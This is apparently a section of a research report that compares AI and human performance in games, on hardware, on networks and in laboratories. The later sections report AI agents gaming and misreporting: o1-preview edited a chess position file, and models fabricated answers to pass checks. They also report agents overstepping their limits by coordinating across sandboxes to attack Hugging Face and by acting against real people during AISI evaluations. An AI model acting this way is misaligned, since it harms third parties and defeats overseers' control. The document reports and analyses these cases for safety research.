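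Results at knight odds show how much this kind of improvement mattered. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, says that the grandmaster David Navara beat an ordinary version of Leela 7–3 in fast games in March 2024. A version trained for odds later beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, 9.5–4.5. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (May 2025) reports that the knight-odds bot beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2. Nakamura did comparatively well, since other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games, according to Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. Nakamura later lost 9.5–4.5 when Leela played without a rook.

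The contrast between Stockfish and Leela's odds bot is sharpest at queen odds. Against Stockfish, titotal, rated 1100, won nine times in ten. In March 2025 Kaufman estimated that a player needed a Lichess blitz rating of about 2550 to break even with Leela's queen-odds bot in serious games of five minutes plus three seconds a move. The two sets of games also differed in other ways, including speed, but so large a gap suggests that much of the queen's value against Stockfish came from the fact that Stockfish did not take human weaknesses into account.

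The volunteers also built a bot, LeelaPieceOdds, that plays without two or more pieces. In 2025 a LessWrong user published *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which gives the bot's results at fourteen handicaps, from two missing knights to a missing queen and two missing rooks, and groups them by the human's rating and speed of play. The author thinks the results overstate the engine's strength by perhaps a couple of hundred rating points, because people who start winning regularly stop playing or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing carry on. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than they would against a human. A commenter added that players resign early because the games don't affect their ratings and Leela always accepts a rematch. One user had played more than a thousand of the games.

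A public challenge in March 2026 avoided some of these problems by offering money. Leela gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights, and $300 would go to the first titled player to score above 50% over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Players at first had three minutes for the whole game, and after 300 games Leela had scored over 86%. Kaufman then added one second per move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), titled players then played more than 400 games at the slower speed, and only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, scored above 50%. He won 20–14 after losing on his first day. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost 25–32, and nobody else came near an even score.

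### Why extra time and fewer pieces help the human

The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz games prove little, because people make simple oversights when they have only seconds to move. In the discussion *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman replied that cheating is harder to detect in long games and that strong players are reluctant to play them for small prizes. He accepted that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in slow games.

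At a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, the chess engine Leela started without a rook in 31 games against humans. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the results alongside earlier blitz games against members of the world's top 50.

| Human's time at rook odds | Average human rating | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's performance rating |
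| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

Giving the human more time reduced the engine's performance by almost 600 points. This figure is approximate because the players differed, and many of those in Jerusalem were teenagers whose ratings may have lagged behind their strength. The organisers estimated that at this slow speed Leela would score 50% against a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds.

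Extra time helps the human much more than the engine. Leela's traps work when the human overlooks something, and a master with enough time can usually find the right reply. In the queen-for-knight challenge, beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so one more second per move added over a minute to a three-minute game. The humans still had to play extremely accurately. Lichess grades each player's moves against Stockfish's choices, and nobody won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, while some players lost with 90% to 92%.

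Closed chess positions, where locked pawns leave the pieces little room to move, help whichever side is satisfied with the position as it stands. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, aged 60 and rated 2473, beat Leela 4.5–3.5 at knight odds in January 2025, with an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move. According to VnExpress, he won the first two games by steering them into closed positions. When Leela gave a much larger handicap, it steered toward closed positions itself, because they made it hard for the human to use the extra material without giving some back.

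Trading pieces increases the human's relative material advantage and leaves the engine with fewer possible moves. At queen odds, the human starts with 39 points of material against 30, a 30% advantage. After both sides have traded off all their bishops and knights, the totals are 27 and 18, a 50% advantage. A LessWrong commenter who had played perhaps 15 ordinary chess games beat LeelaPieceOdds on about the tenth attempt, with Leela missing both bishops and both knights. Once Leela was down to a king and a rook, the commenter could check every move it might make. The commenter concluded that superhuman search is much more powerful in a large space than in a small one, and doubted that the same approach would have worked if Leela had kept two more pieces.

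This fits the view that an open-ended world widens the advantage, but trades change both the balance of material and the number of options. In Hex, the board size can vary while both sides keep equal resources.

### Larger boards

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped grid, and the first to connect their two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs with varying amounts of computing power on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and had them play about 700 million evaluation games. Another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could set perfect play at a rating of zero and measure how far below it each program fell.

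Between random and perfect play, ten times as much computing power added about 500 rating points on every board. The computing power needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step up in board size. The curve Jones fitted to the results can be used to calculate the lead of a program trained with 10^14 arithmetic operations over one trained with 10^13.

| Board | Weaker program | Stronger program | Lead | Stronger program's expected score |
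| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5×5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 6×6 | −350 | 0 | 350 | 88% |
| 7×7 | −780 | −270 | 510 | 95% |
| 8×8 | −1210 | −700 | 510 | 95% |
| 9×9 | −1640 | −1130 | 510 | 95% |

On the 5×5 Hex board, both programs play perfectly, so the stronger one has no advantage. It gains a lead once the board is too large for the weaker program to master. The lead grows until the stronger program can't master the board either, and then stays the same. These results from real games match the pattern that the toy model of search produced from assumed numbers.

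In the toy model, a searcher who examines m options beats one who examines n with probability m / (m + n), so a searcher who examines twice as many options wins two times in three. Jones found roughly the same win rate for doubling computing power in Hex. He remarked on the similarity but thought it might be a coincidence. For a tenfold advantage, the toy model predicts a win rate of 91%, and the Hex curve gives about 95%.

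The toy model assumes that the searchers can judge whatever they find, but Hex programs have to learn to do this. On a big enough board, a program with too little training plays no better than random. If Jones's curve continued beyond the boards he tested, both programs in the table would play randomly on a board of about 14×14, and the lead would disappear. Heninger and Johnson described the same two extremes for prediction. An open-ended world's position between them depends on how good the superintelligence is, and we can't determine that from the Hex results.

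In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found similar returns to computing power in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. All of these games have short rules, no luck and no hidden information.

### Adding chance

*Measuring skill and chance in games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2020) uses the spread of players' Elo ratings to measure how much luck matters in many different games. Ratings spread far apart in a game of skill, but with enough data they come out nearly equal in a game of pure chance, because nobody is reliably better than anyone else. The data included 4.25 million chess games and about 192,000 online two-player poker tournaments with a $3.50 entry fee.

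| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Win rate of a player one standard deviation better | Matches needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go | 278.9 | 83.3% | 1 |
| Chess | 171.7 | 72.9% | 3 |
| Backgammon | 24.8 | 53.6% | 89 |
| Two-player poker | 22.9 | 53.3% | 105 |

The last column gives the number of matches the better player must play to have a 75% chance of winning more than half. Chance greatly shrinks the better player's lead in a single match. Poker involves both chance and hidden cards, so its results alone can't show which is responsible. Backgammon has no hidden information and differs from chess mainly in its dice, and its ratings are almost as compressed as poker's.

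Duersch and colleagues also replaced a random share of the chess results with coin flips and recalculated the ratings. They had to replace half of the results before the spread of ratings fell to 44.9, and about three quarters before it matched poker's. But skill can already take people further in poker than this comparison suggests. Poker's ratings imply that a player in the top 1% beats one in the bottom 1% about 67% of the time. If three quarters of all games were coin flips, a player who won all the remaining games would win only 62.5% overall.

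A narrow spread may also mean that the players are alike. People who lose heavily at poker tend to quit, and the best professionals don't usually play for $3.50. The figures describe differences among humans, and a much better player could be further ahead than any of them. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017. The organisers had it play 120,000 hands to be sure its lead was not luck.

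Poker professionals make a living from small advantages by playing many games and seeking out weak opponents. The average difference between opponents was 0.66 standard deviations in the chess data and 1.32 in two-player poker. An agent that can choose its contests recovers some of the advantage that chance takes away. Unlike a chess program, which has to play any opponent it is given, an agent in the world could often decide whom to deal with and when.

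### Hidden information and real time

Hidden information can protect a weaker player even without dice. Suppose two players each secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses by tossing a coin wins half the time against any opponent, including a superintelligence. In more complicated games, the best strategy also involves some random choices, and an opponent who guesses right can profit from them. But human players seldom randomise well, and a program that recognises their habits can exploit them.

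Fog of War chess is chess with hidden information, in which players see only the squares they can move to. The program Obscuro won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human, according to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025). That score implies a lead of about 240 rating points, compared with nearly 700 for Stockfish over Carlsen in ordinary chess. Because the match was short, Obscuro's true chance of winning a game could be between about 56% and 94%.

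Stratego hides much more information, because each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. A game often lasts hundreds of moves. DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games against people in 2022, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*, but it did not surpass the best players. Another program, Ataraxos, did so in 2025. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. An earlier version of the same paper, *Superhuman AI for Stratego* (2025), reports that training it cost only a few thousand dollars.

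When DeepNash appeared, a LessWrong commenter guessed that a fairly strong human who took big risks could beat a perfect Stratego player 10% to 20% of the time. An experienced player replied that this might be right for good players, because some decisions resemble rock-paper-scissors, but that novices have no such chance against experts. Niemeijer's one win and four draws fit the guess reasonably well, though he might have done worse against a better program.

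Real-time games also require players to act without waiting for the opponent to move. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the war game StarCraft II, is the best-known early example of an AI that plays such games. StarCraft hides most of the enemy's actions and gives a player about 10^26 possible actions at each step. An early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018. Critics pointed out that it could issue bursts of precise commands far faster than any human, so part of its lead came from speed rather than better plans. It also saw the whole visible map at once. In January 2019, one of the professionals beat a version that had to move a camera around the map as humans do.

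*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes the final version of the program, which still saw the game through a camera view and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, a very high level but not clearly above the best. The limits made the test of planning fairer, but they also removed an advantage that a superintelligence would keep when working through computers, though in physical work its machines would impose their own limits.

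A program has since beaten the best humans at Generals.io, a simpler real-time game in which players expand across a map they can only partly see and try to capture the enemy's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes the program, which was trained for seven days on four graphics processors. The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

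| Game | Feature added | Program's score against a leading human | Equivalent rating lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog of War chess | hidden information | 80% | 241 |
| Stratego | hidden information | 85% | 301 |
| Generals.io | hidden information, real time | 74% and 64% | 180 and 100 |

All of these leads are smaller than the one in ordinary chess. This fits the narrowing reading, but it could also be because chess programs have had decades of improvement, while these programs are among the first to surpass people at their games. Deep Blue beat Kasparov only 3.5–2.5 in 1997, a lead of about 60 Elo points, which greatly understated how far machines could surpass people at chess. In Stratego, the program's record against humans went from good to dominant in three years, with no change to the game. A fair comparison would need programs that have stopped improving.

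### Unfamiliar positions in Go

An open-ended setting also contains more situations that an agent has never met, and even a superhuman player can do very badly in one of these. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although human amateurs could beat the new program.

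Its main method was to let KataGo form a ring around a group of the attacker's stones, then surround that ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. People could learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, a cycle that Elo ratings can't describe. KataGo is generally the stronger player, but it lost its lead in a part of the game that it had rarely reached in its own practice. A larger space of options therefore gives the weaker side more places to look for a weakness, which counts against the view that an open-ended world widens a superintelligence's advantage.

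KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained adversaries still beat every defended program most of the time, usually with another version of the ring.

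The attackers had advantages that people facing a superintelligence might lack. They could play the same copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and it didn't learn from its defeats. A superintelligence that noticed a losing pattern could change its play after one game. KataGo also can't reason in words about why a ring is vulnerable, which even a beginner can do after an explanation. But people who kept a copy of an AI system could search it for weaknesses in the same way, and the Go results suggest they might find some even in a system far better than they are.

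### Known rules and free practice

Each practice game took the programs in these experiments very little time and few resources. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, and the Leela team generates around 400,000 games to train a bot for a new handicap. At one game a day, those 400,000 games would take about 1,100 years. In a drug trial or a war, a single attempt can take longer than a day and may destroy the means of making another. We can't tell from game results how much of its lead a program would keep if it had, for example, only 20 practice games. Humans might then be ahead, since they can learn the basics of a new game from a page of instructions and a few attempts.

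The programs were also given the definition of a win and the moves they could make. In a game with hidden information, such as Stratego, a player cannot see the rank of an opponent's piece but still knows every rank it could have. A biologist studying an unfamiliar disease, by contrast, may not know which kinds of cause to consider. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) comes closest to an exception, because it learned to play chess and Go without a built-in model of how moves change the board. It still needed an enormous number of practice games with clear results, and the rules stayed the same throughout.

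Fixed rules also remove the options that matter most to the argument that an open-ended world widens a superintelligence's advantage. An engine that is a queen down cannot take control of the opponent's pieces or invent a new one, and none of these contests allowed tampering with the board. The odds results may therefore underestimate what a superintelligence could do with few resources. They may also overestimate it, because the Leela bots could learn where people go wrong from a vast record of human chess, and no such record exists for situations that people have never faced.

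## Machine search on real hardware and networks, where feedback is fast

A program that controls a real chip or works on a computer network can use whatever the equipment allows beyond what its programmers gave it, unlike a chess engine that plays within the rules. It can also often test an idea within seconds. Openness should increase a machine's advantage here if it does so anywhere, since even Luuk exempts digital domains from his limit on pace.

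Programs in such settings have repeatedly surprised the people in charge of them, but a surprising option may be either overlooked or unforeseeable. An option is overlooked if people already knew enough to list it but nobody in charge thought of it or guarded against it. It is unforeseeable if listing it would have taken facts nobody had or a calculation nobody could do. The argument about strong cognitive uncontainability needs unforeseeable options, because overlooked ones show only that people have limited time and attention. The two are hard to tell apart in hindsight, since almost any trick looks obvious once explained. A better clue than obviousness is whether people had described or blocked the same kind of option beforehand.

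### Circuits that evolved on a workbench

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection, to design a circuit on a real chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) explains that software can change what each of the chip's small logic cells does and which neighbours it connects to. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to give one steady voltage when it received a 1 kHz signal and another when it received a 10 kHz signal. This is easy with a clock or a few timing components, but the circuit had neither. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, but the signals' periods were roughly 100,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

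The algorithm started with 50 random configurations. It loaded each one onto the chip, fed it ten half-second bursts of signal, and scored how much the average output differed between the two frequencies. To make the next generation, it kept the best configuration and filled the other 49 places by recombining and mutating configurations, favouring those with high scores. By about generation 4,100 the best circuit worked without visible errors, and Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. The run involved about 250,000 tests of five seconds each and took two to three weeks, while he worked on something else. The algorithm tried only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^542 configurations that 1,800 bits allow.

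Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered to the finished circuit. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. When he loaded the configuration onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and evolution needed another 100 generations to restore perfect performance. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but began to make errors when he warmed the chip with a 60-watt bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

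Engineers already knew that neighbouring components can disturb one another. They normally rule out designs that depend on this, because designing one on paper would require solving equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. So Thompson's algorithm used a familiar kind of effect, but no human could have worked out this particular circuit in advance.

In the best-known sequel, the search made use of something the experimenters had overlooked. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a circuit that oscillates steadily at 25 kHz, using ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The equipment loaded each circuit, waited five milliseconds for the signal to settle, and then took 20 readings over two milliseconds. Ten of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating,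 by amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs with the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial.

Layzell's scoring rule had made this possible. Random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate, so he rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give evolution somewhere to start. He gave no credit for frequencies of 60 Hz or below, so that the 50 Hz hum of the mains would not count as an oscillation. But he missed another source of interference, which a radio engineer looking at the board might have pointed out.

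Other circuits relied on the equipment around them. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed to ground through it. Some of the true oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing a circuit's transistors with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%.

A genetic algorithm uses no knowledge of electronics, so these experiments show how many usable effects a piece of hardware contains, but little about what intelligence adds. The search was possible because each test was quick. At one test a day, Thompson's 250,000 tests would have taken almost 700 years. The feedback also had to reward the small improvements that evolution needs. His earlier attempts failed because they scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold.

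Bird and Layzell argue that nobody could have found the radio in a simulation, because a programmer has to specify in advance how a circuit can interact with its surroundings. When they simulated the evolved oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected, the circuits did not oscillate. They could reproduce the oscilloscope's effect only by adding the oscilloscope to the model. This supports Lee's view that simulators leave out things their builders do not yet know to be important. A superintelligence looking for such effects would therefore need real hardware, though for electronics that would hardly slow it down.

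### Language models that changed the stored position

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would break the rules of a game they could not otherwise win. Between 10 January and 13 February 2025, it ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models, telling them to beat the chess engine Stockfish. None of the models plays chess nearly as well as Stockfish, but they could access the files on the computer running the game. In one game, according to TIME, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". It changed the file that stored the board position, and its opponent resigned.

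| Model | Tried to cheat without a hint | Succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 37% of trials | 6% of trials |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11% | 0% |
| o1, o3-mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% (only after hints) | 0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 0% | 0% |

Even o1-preview succeeded in only about one in six of its attempts to cheat. The rates are approximate because developers change their models without announcing it, Palisade's director Jeffrey Ladish told TIME. o1-preview had cheated more often in preliminary tests, and the researchers could not give R1 as much time to think because it was in heavy demand during the study. According to Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, other people questioned the study's conclusions almost as soon as TIME's article appeared.

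The altered position was foreseeable. Ten years earlier, Arbital had listed switching pieces on the board among a real-world chess player's options, and Palisade set up the experiment to see whether models would do something similar. The study is more useful as an example of how extra options can change who wins than as evidence of unforeseeable moves. Once the contest included the computer, the model won some games despite being weaker at chess, because it could do things that Stockfish could not. Its advantage was breadth of ability, which a superintelligence would have by definition.

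Later work suggests that this willingness to use unintended options is common. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) studied specification gaming, in which a model gets a high score through an action that its developers or users did not intend. In one of their eight settings, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty. A program will check only that every answer exists and has the right format, and this information is available to the model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of an article it had never seen.

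All the frontier models the researchers tested did something like this at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models, in which developers had made the second model by training the first to reason with reinforcement learning. In every pair, the second model exploited flaws in its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. Telling a model not to exploit a particular flaw, or giving it a way to abandon the task, reduced the rate but not to zero.

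Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues planted all of these opportunities themselves and deliberately chose ones that take little skill to exploit. Their results therefore measure how readily models take an unintended option, and can't show whether models find options that people would have missed.

### Attacks on simulated company networks

Cyber evaluations address that question more directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and directs AI models to attack them. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that an attacker can take over completely in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps. It did so in three of ten attempts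 and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed. The rise from three successes to six could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in more than a third of such comparisons.

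| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
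| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two earlier ranges are small networks to which the attacker already has access. They have no human defenders, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. This matters a great deal for a long chain of steps. Suppose each try at a step works half the time, independently of the others. An attacker who gets five tries at every step will complete all 32 steps about 36% of the time. If defenders throw the attacker out after the first failure, the chance falls to about one in four billion. Real defenders would make less difference than this, because a model would prepare more carefully if failures had consequences, but they can make it risky to learn by trial and error. AISI also found that Mythos Preview was still making more progress as it approached the limit on how much text it could process, so it could benefit from more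 search when failed tries are not penalized.

The designers of The Last Ones planted the route through it, so they had foreseen it. A harder range, Zero Energy, is a better test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that this network has stronger security and no deliberately planted route. Two OpenAI models still got through it in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop the models from helping with attacks.

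*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI's cyber range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to a Russian news report, *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026). Comparing the five months with the five hours doesn't measure the model's advantage over humans, because building a secure network and breaking into one are different jobs. A fair comparison would require human experts to attack the same network.

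The three models on Zero Energy faced the same network with the same fast feedback. One always failed, while the other two always succeeded by finding options that the weaker one never reached. The evolved circuits could not show this effect of a better searcher, because the search that produced them involved no intelligence that anyone could vary. This is the second step of the argument about search, observed outside a game, although between AI models and not between an AI and humans.

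It is less clear that any of those options was unforeseeable. AISI observed the two models carrying out original security research on their own, which it had not seen models do before. Such research could turn up a weakness that nobody had known to look for. But *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) mentions at least one ordinary weakness in the network, a misconfiguration that the designers had overlooked. The designers had consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on the subject, so the oversight was not due to carelessness or a lack of expertise. A network has so many settings that even specialists with months to check them will leave a weakness.

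An overlooked weakness is as damaging to the defender as an unforeseeable one, but people can find and close it first, with the help of AI systems that test just as quickly. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, disconnect systems that don't need the Internet, and watch continuously for intruders. He accepts that none of this is new and says that the necessary tools already exist. If he is right, the contest on networks depends mostly on who checks faster and more thoroughly, and the defenders' main handicap is how long people take to act on what they find.

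Haigh also cautions that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and AISI regards the result as a conservative estimate of what the two models can do.

### Agents that went beyond their tests

During 2026, AI agents under evaluation also reached real systems that their operators had not meant them to touch. The most serious case that investigators have described in detail took place at OpenAI in July. OpenAI was testing agents on a set of security tasks called ExploitGym, and the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating.

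*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. A summary under the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board between 7 and 13 July. Each was supposed to be working in its own sandbox, a closed environment separate from the others. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheated answers. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as the independent investigators (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

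People had foreseen the general possibility long before. In Yudkowsky's 2015 tic-tac-toe example, the machine also gets onto the Internet to win a game that its makers thought was closed, and Palisade had shown a year before the incident that models would tamper with a contest they were losing. In that sense OpenAI overlooked a known type of risk. It is more plausible that nobody had planned for the scale of the agents' cooperation, since separate sandboxes should have kept them apart. But that was a failure of isolation, a risk people understood well enough to build the sandboxes. The outcome alone can't show whether an expert could have predicted exactly how the isolation failed.

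AISI disclosed an incident of its own in August. In a small number of runs of a cyber evaluation, its agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the evaluators had given the agents Internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. They had not expected the agents to use it in this way. This is the clearest example among the 2026 cases of an option that people overlooked, rather than one they could not imagine.

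AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Before resuming most of its work, it restricted Internet access, reconsidered how it designs its tests, and began to monitor them in real time. The addition of real-time monitoring suggests that the agents had been getting faster feedback than the people in charge. An agent on a network usually learns within seconds whether an action worked, while an evaluator who reads the records after the run finds out too late to intervene.

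## Laboratories and robots: slow feedback and physical materials

Tests on a network take seconds, but a chemist may wait until the next day for a result, and a doctor testing a treatment may wait months. Lee expects such delays to hold a superintelligence back, while Luuk's model implies that they matter less if good judgement lets the superintelligence skip tests. Laboratory results from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how many tests current AI systems can skip.

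### Faster thinking or fewer rounds

In an example made up for this report, a research project takes ten years, with four years of thinking and six of testing. The testing has five rounds of 1.2 years each, and the researchers need each round's results to plan the next.

| Change to the project | Years needed | Gain in speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 1 |
| Instant thinking | 6 | 1.7 |
| Instant thinking, each round half as long | 3 | 3.3 |
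| Instant thinking, two rounds instead of five | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Instant thinking, one round instead of five | 1.2 | 8.3 |

Reducing the number of rounds speeds up the project more than faster thinking does. Instant thinking alone makes the project 1.7 times as fast, but needing only one round makes it about 8 times as fast.

A superintelligence might also run its tests in parallel by preparing for every result in advance. If each round had ten possible results, and each result called for a different next test, covering every path through five rounds would take 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 tests, all within the first 1.2 years. If the superintelligence could rule out all but two results each time, 31 tests would be enough. Good judgement therefore makes parallel testing practical, except when a later test needs something that an earlier one produces, such as mice bred from the previous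 round's mice.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2026), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, make a similar calculation for a 36-month biomedical project. They assume 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months of biological processes, such as cell growth, that can't be sped up. If AI does the thinking and writing 100 times as fast, the project takes 12.2 months. If robots also do the rest of the laboratory work 25 times as fast, it takes 3.6 months, including the three months of biological processes.

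This calculation keeps the number of experiments fixed. But if the 12 months of laboratory work consist of three equal rounds and a better reasoner needs only one, the project takes about 4.2 months without robots, almost as fast as doing all three rounds with robots.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight experienced biomedical researchers about these speeds. Seven thought 25 times was too high for carrying out experiments, and seven thought 100 times was too high for generating hypotheses. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb results to be at least a moderate limit. Some of that delay would not affect a superintelligence working for its own ends. Journals take between 91 and 639 days to publish a submitted paper, but the superintelligence could use its results without publishing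 them.

### Designing proteins and DNA

Protein design offers the clearest evidence that AI can reduce the number of physical tests. Antibodies are proteins that stick to a particular target, such as part of a virus, and many modern drugs are antibodies. Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) describes a model that designs new antibodies without a known antibody for the same target to copy from. The company tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets, and 16% of the designs stuck to their target. Going from design to laboratory results took less than two weeks.

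According to a company announcement in Pharma Focus Europe, *Chai Discovery Unveils Chai-2 Breakthrough* (2025), earlier methods had success rates below 0.1%, compared with 16% for Chai-2. That increase would cut the number of candidates a laboratory has to test for each success from at least 1,000 to about six. These are the company's own figures, but an improvement of this size would let one small plate replace a large screening programme.

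Only about half of the targets produced a working antibody. If every design had an independent 16% chance of working, 20 designs per target would have produced at least one success for 97% of targets. The model must therefore do well on some targets and badly on others. *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (2026) reports the same pattern for current antibody-design programs. Programs can generate and score many candidates at once, but cost, time and capacity limit how many a laboratory can make. A scoring program that passes too many bad candidates wastes laboratory time, but a strict one may reject the few good designs and leave the researchers to start again.

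Repeated rounds of laboratory testing still help. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) reports an experiment with aptamers, which are short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a target. In each round, AI agents designed about 1,000 candidates, a laboratory tested them, and the agents used the results to design the next round. The table shows how many of the newly designed candidates bound to each of two proteins.

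| Target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thrombin | 0 of 167 (0%) | 54 of 208 (26.0%) | 131 of 311 (42.1%) |
| Myoglobin | 20 of 196 (10.2%) | 9 of 244 (3.7%) | 184 of 549 (33.5%) |

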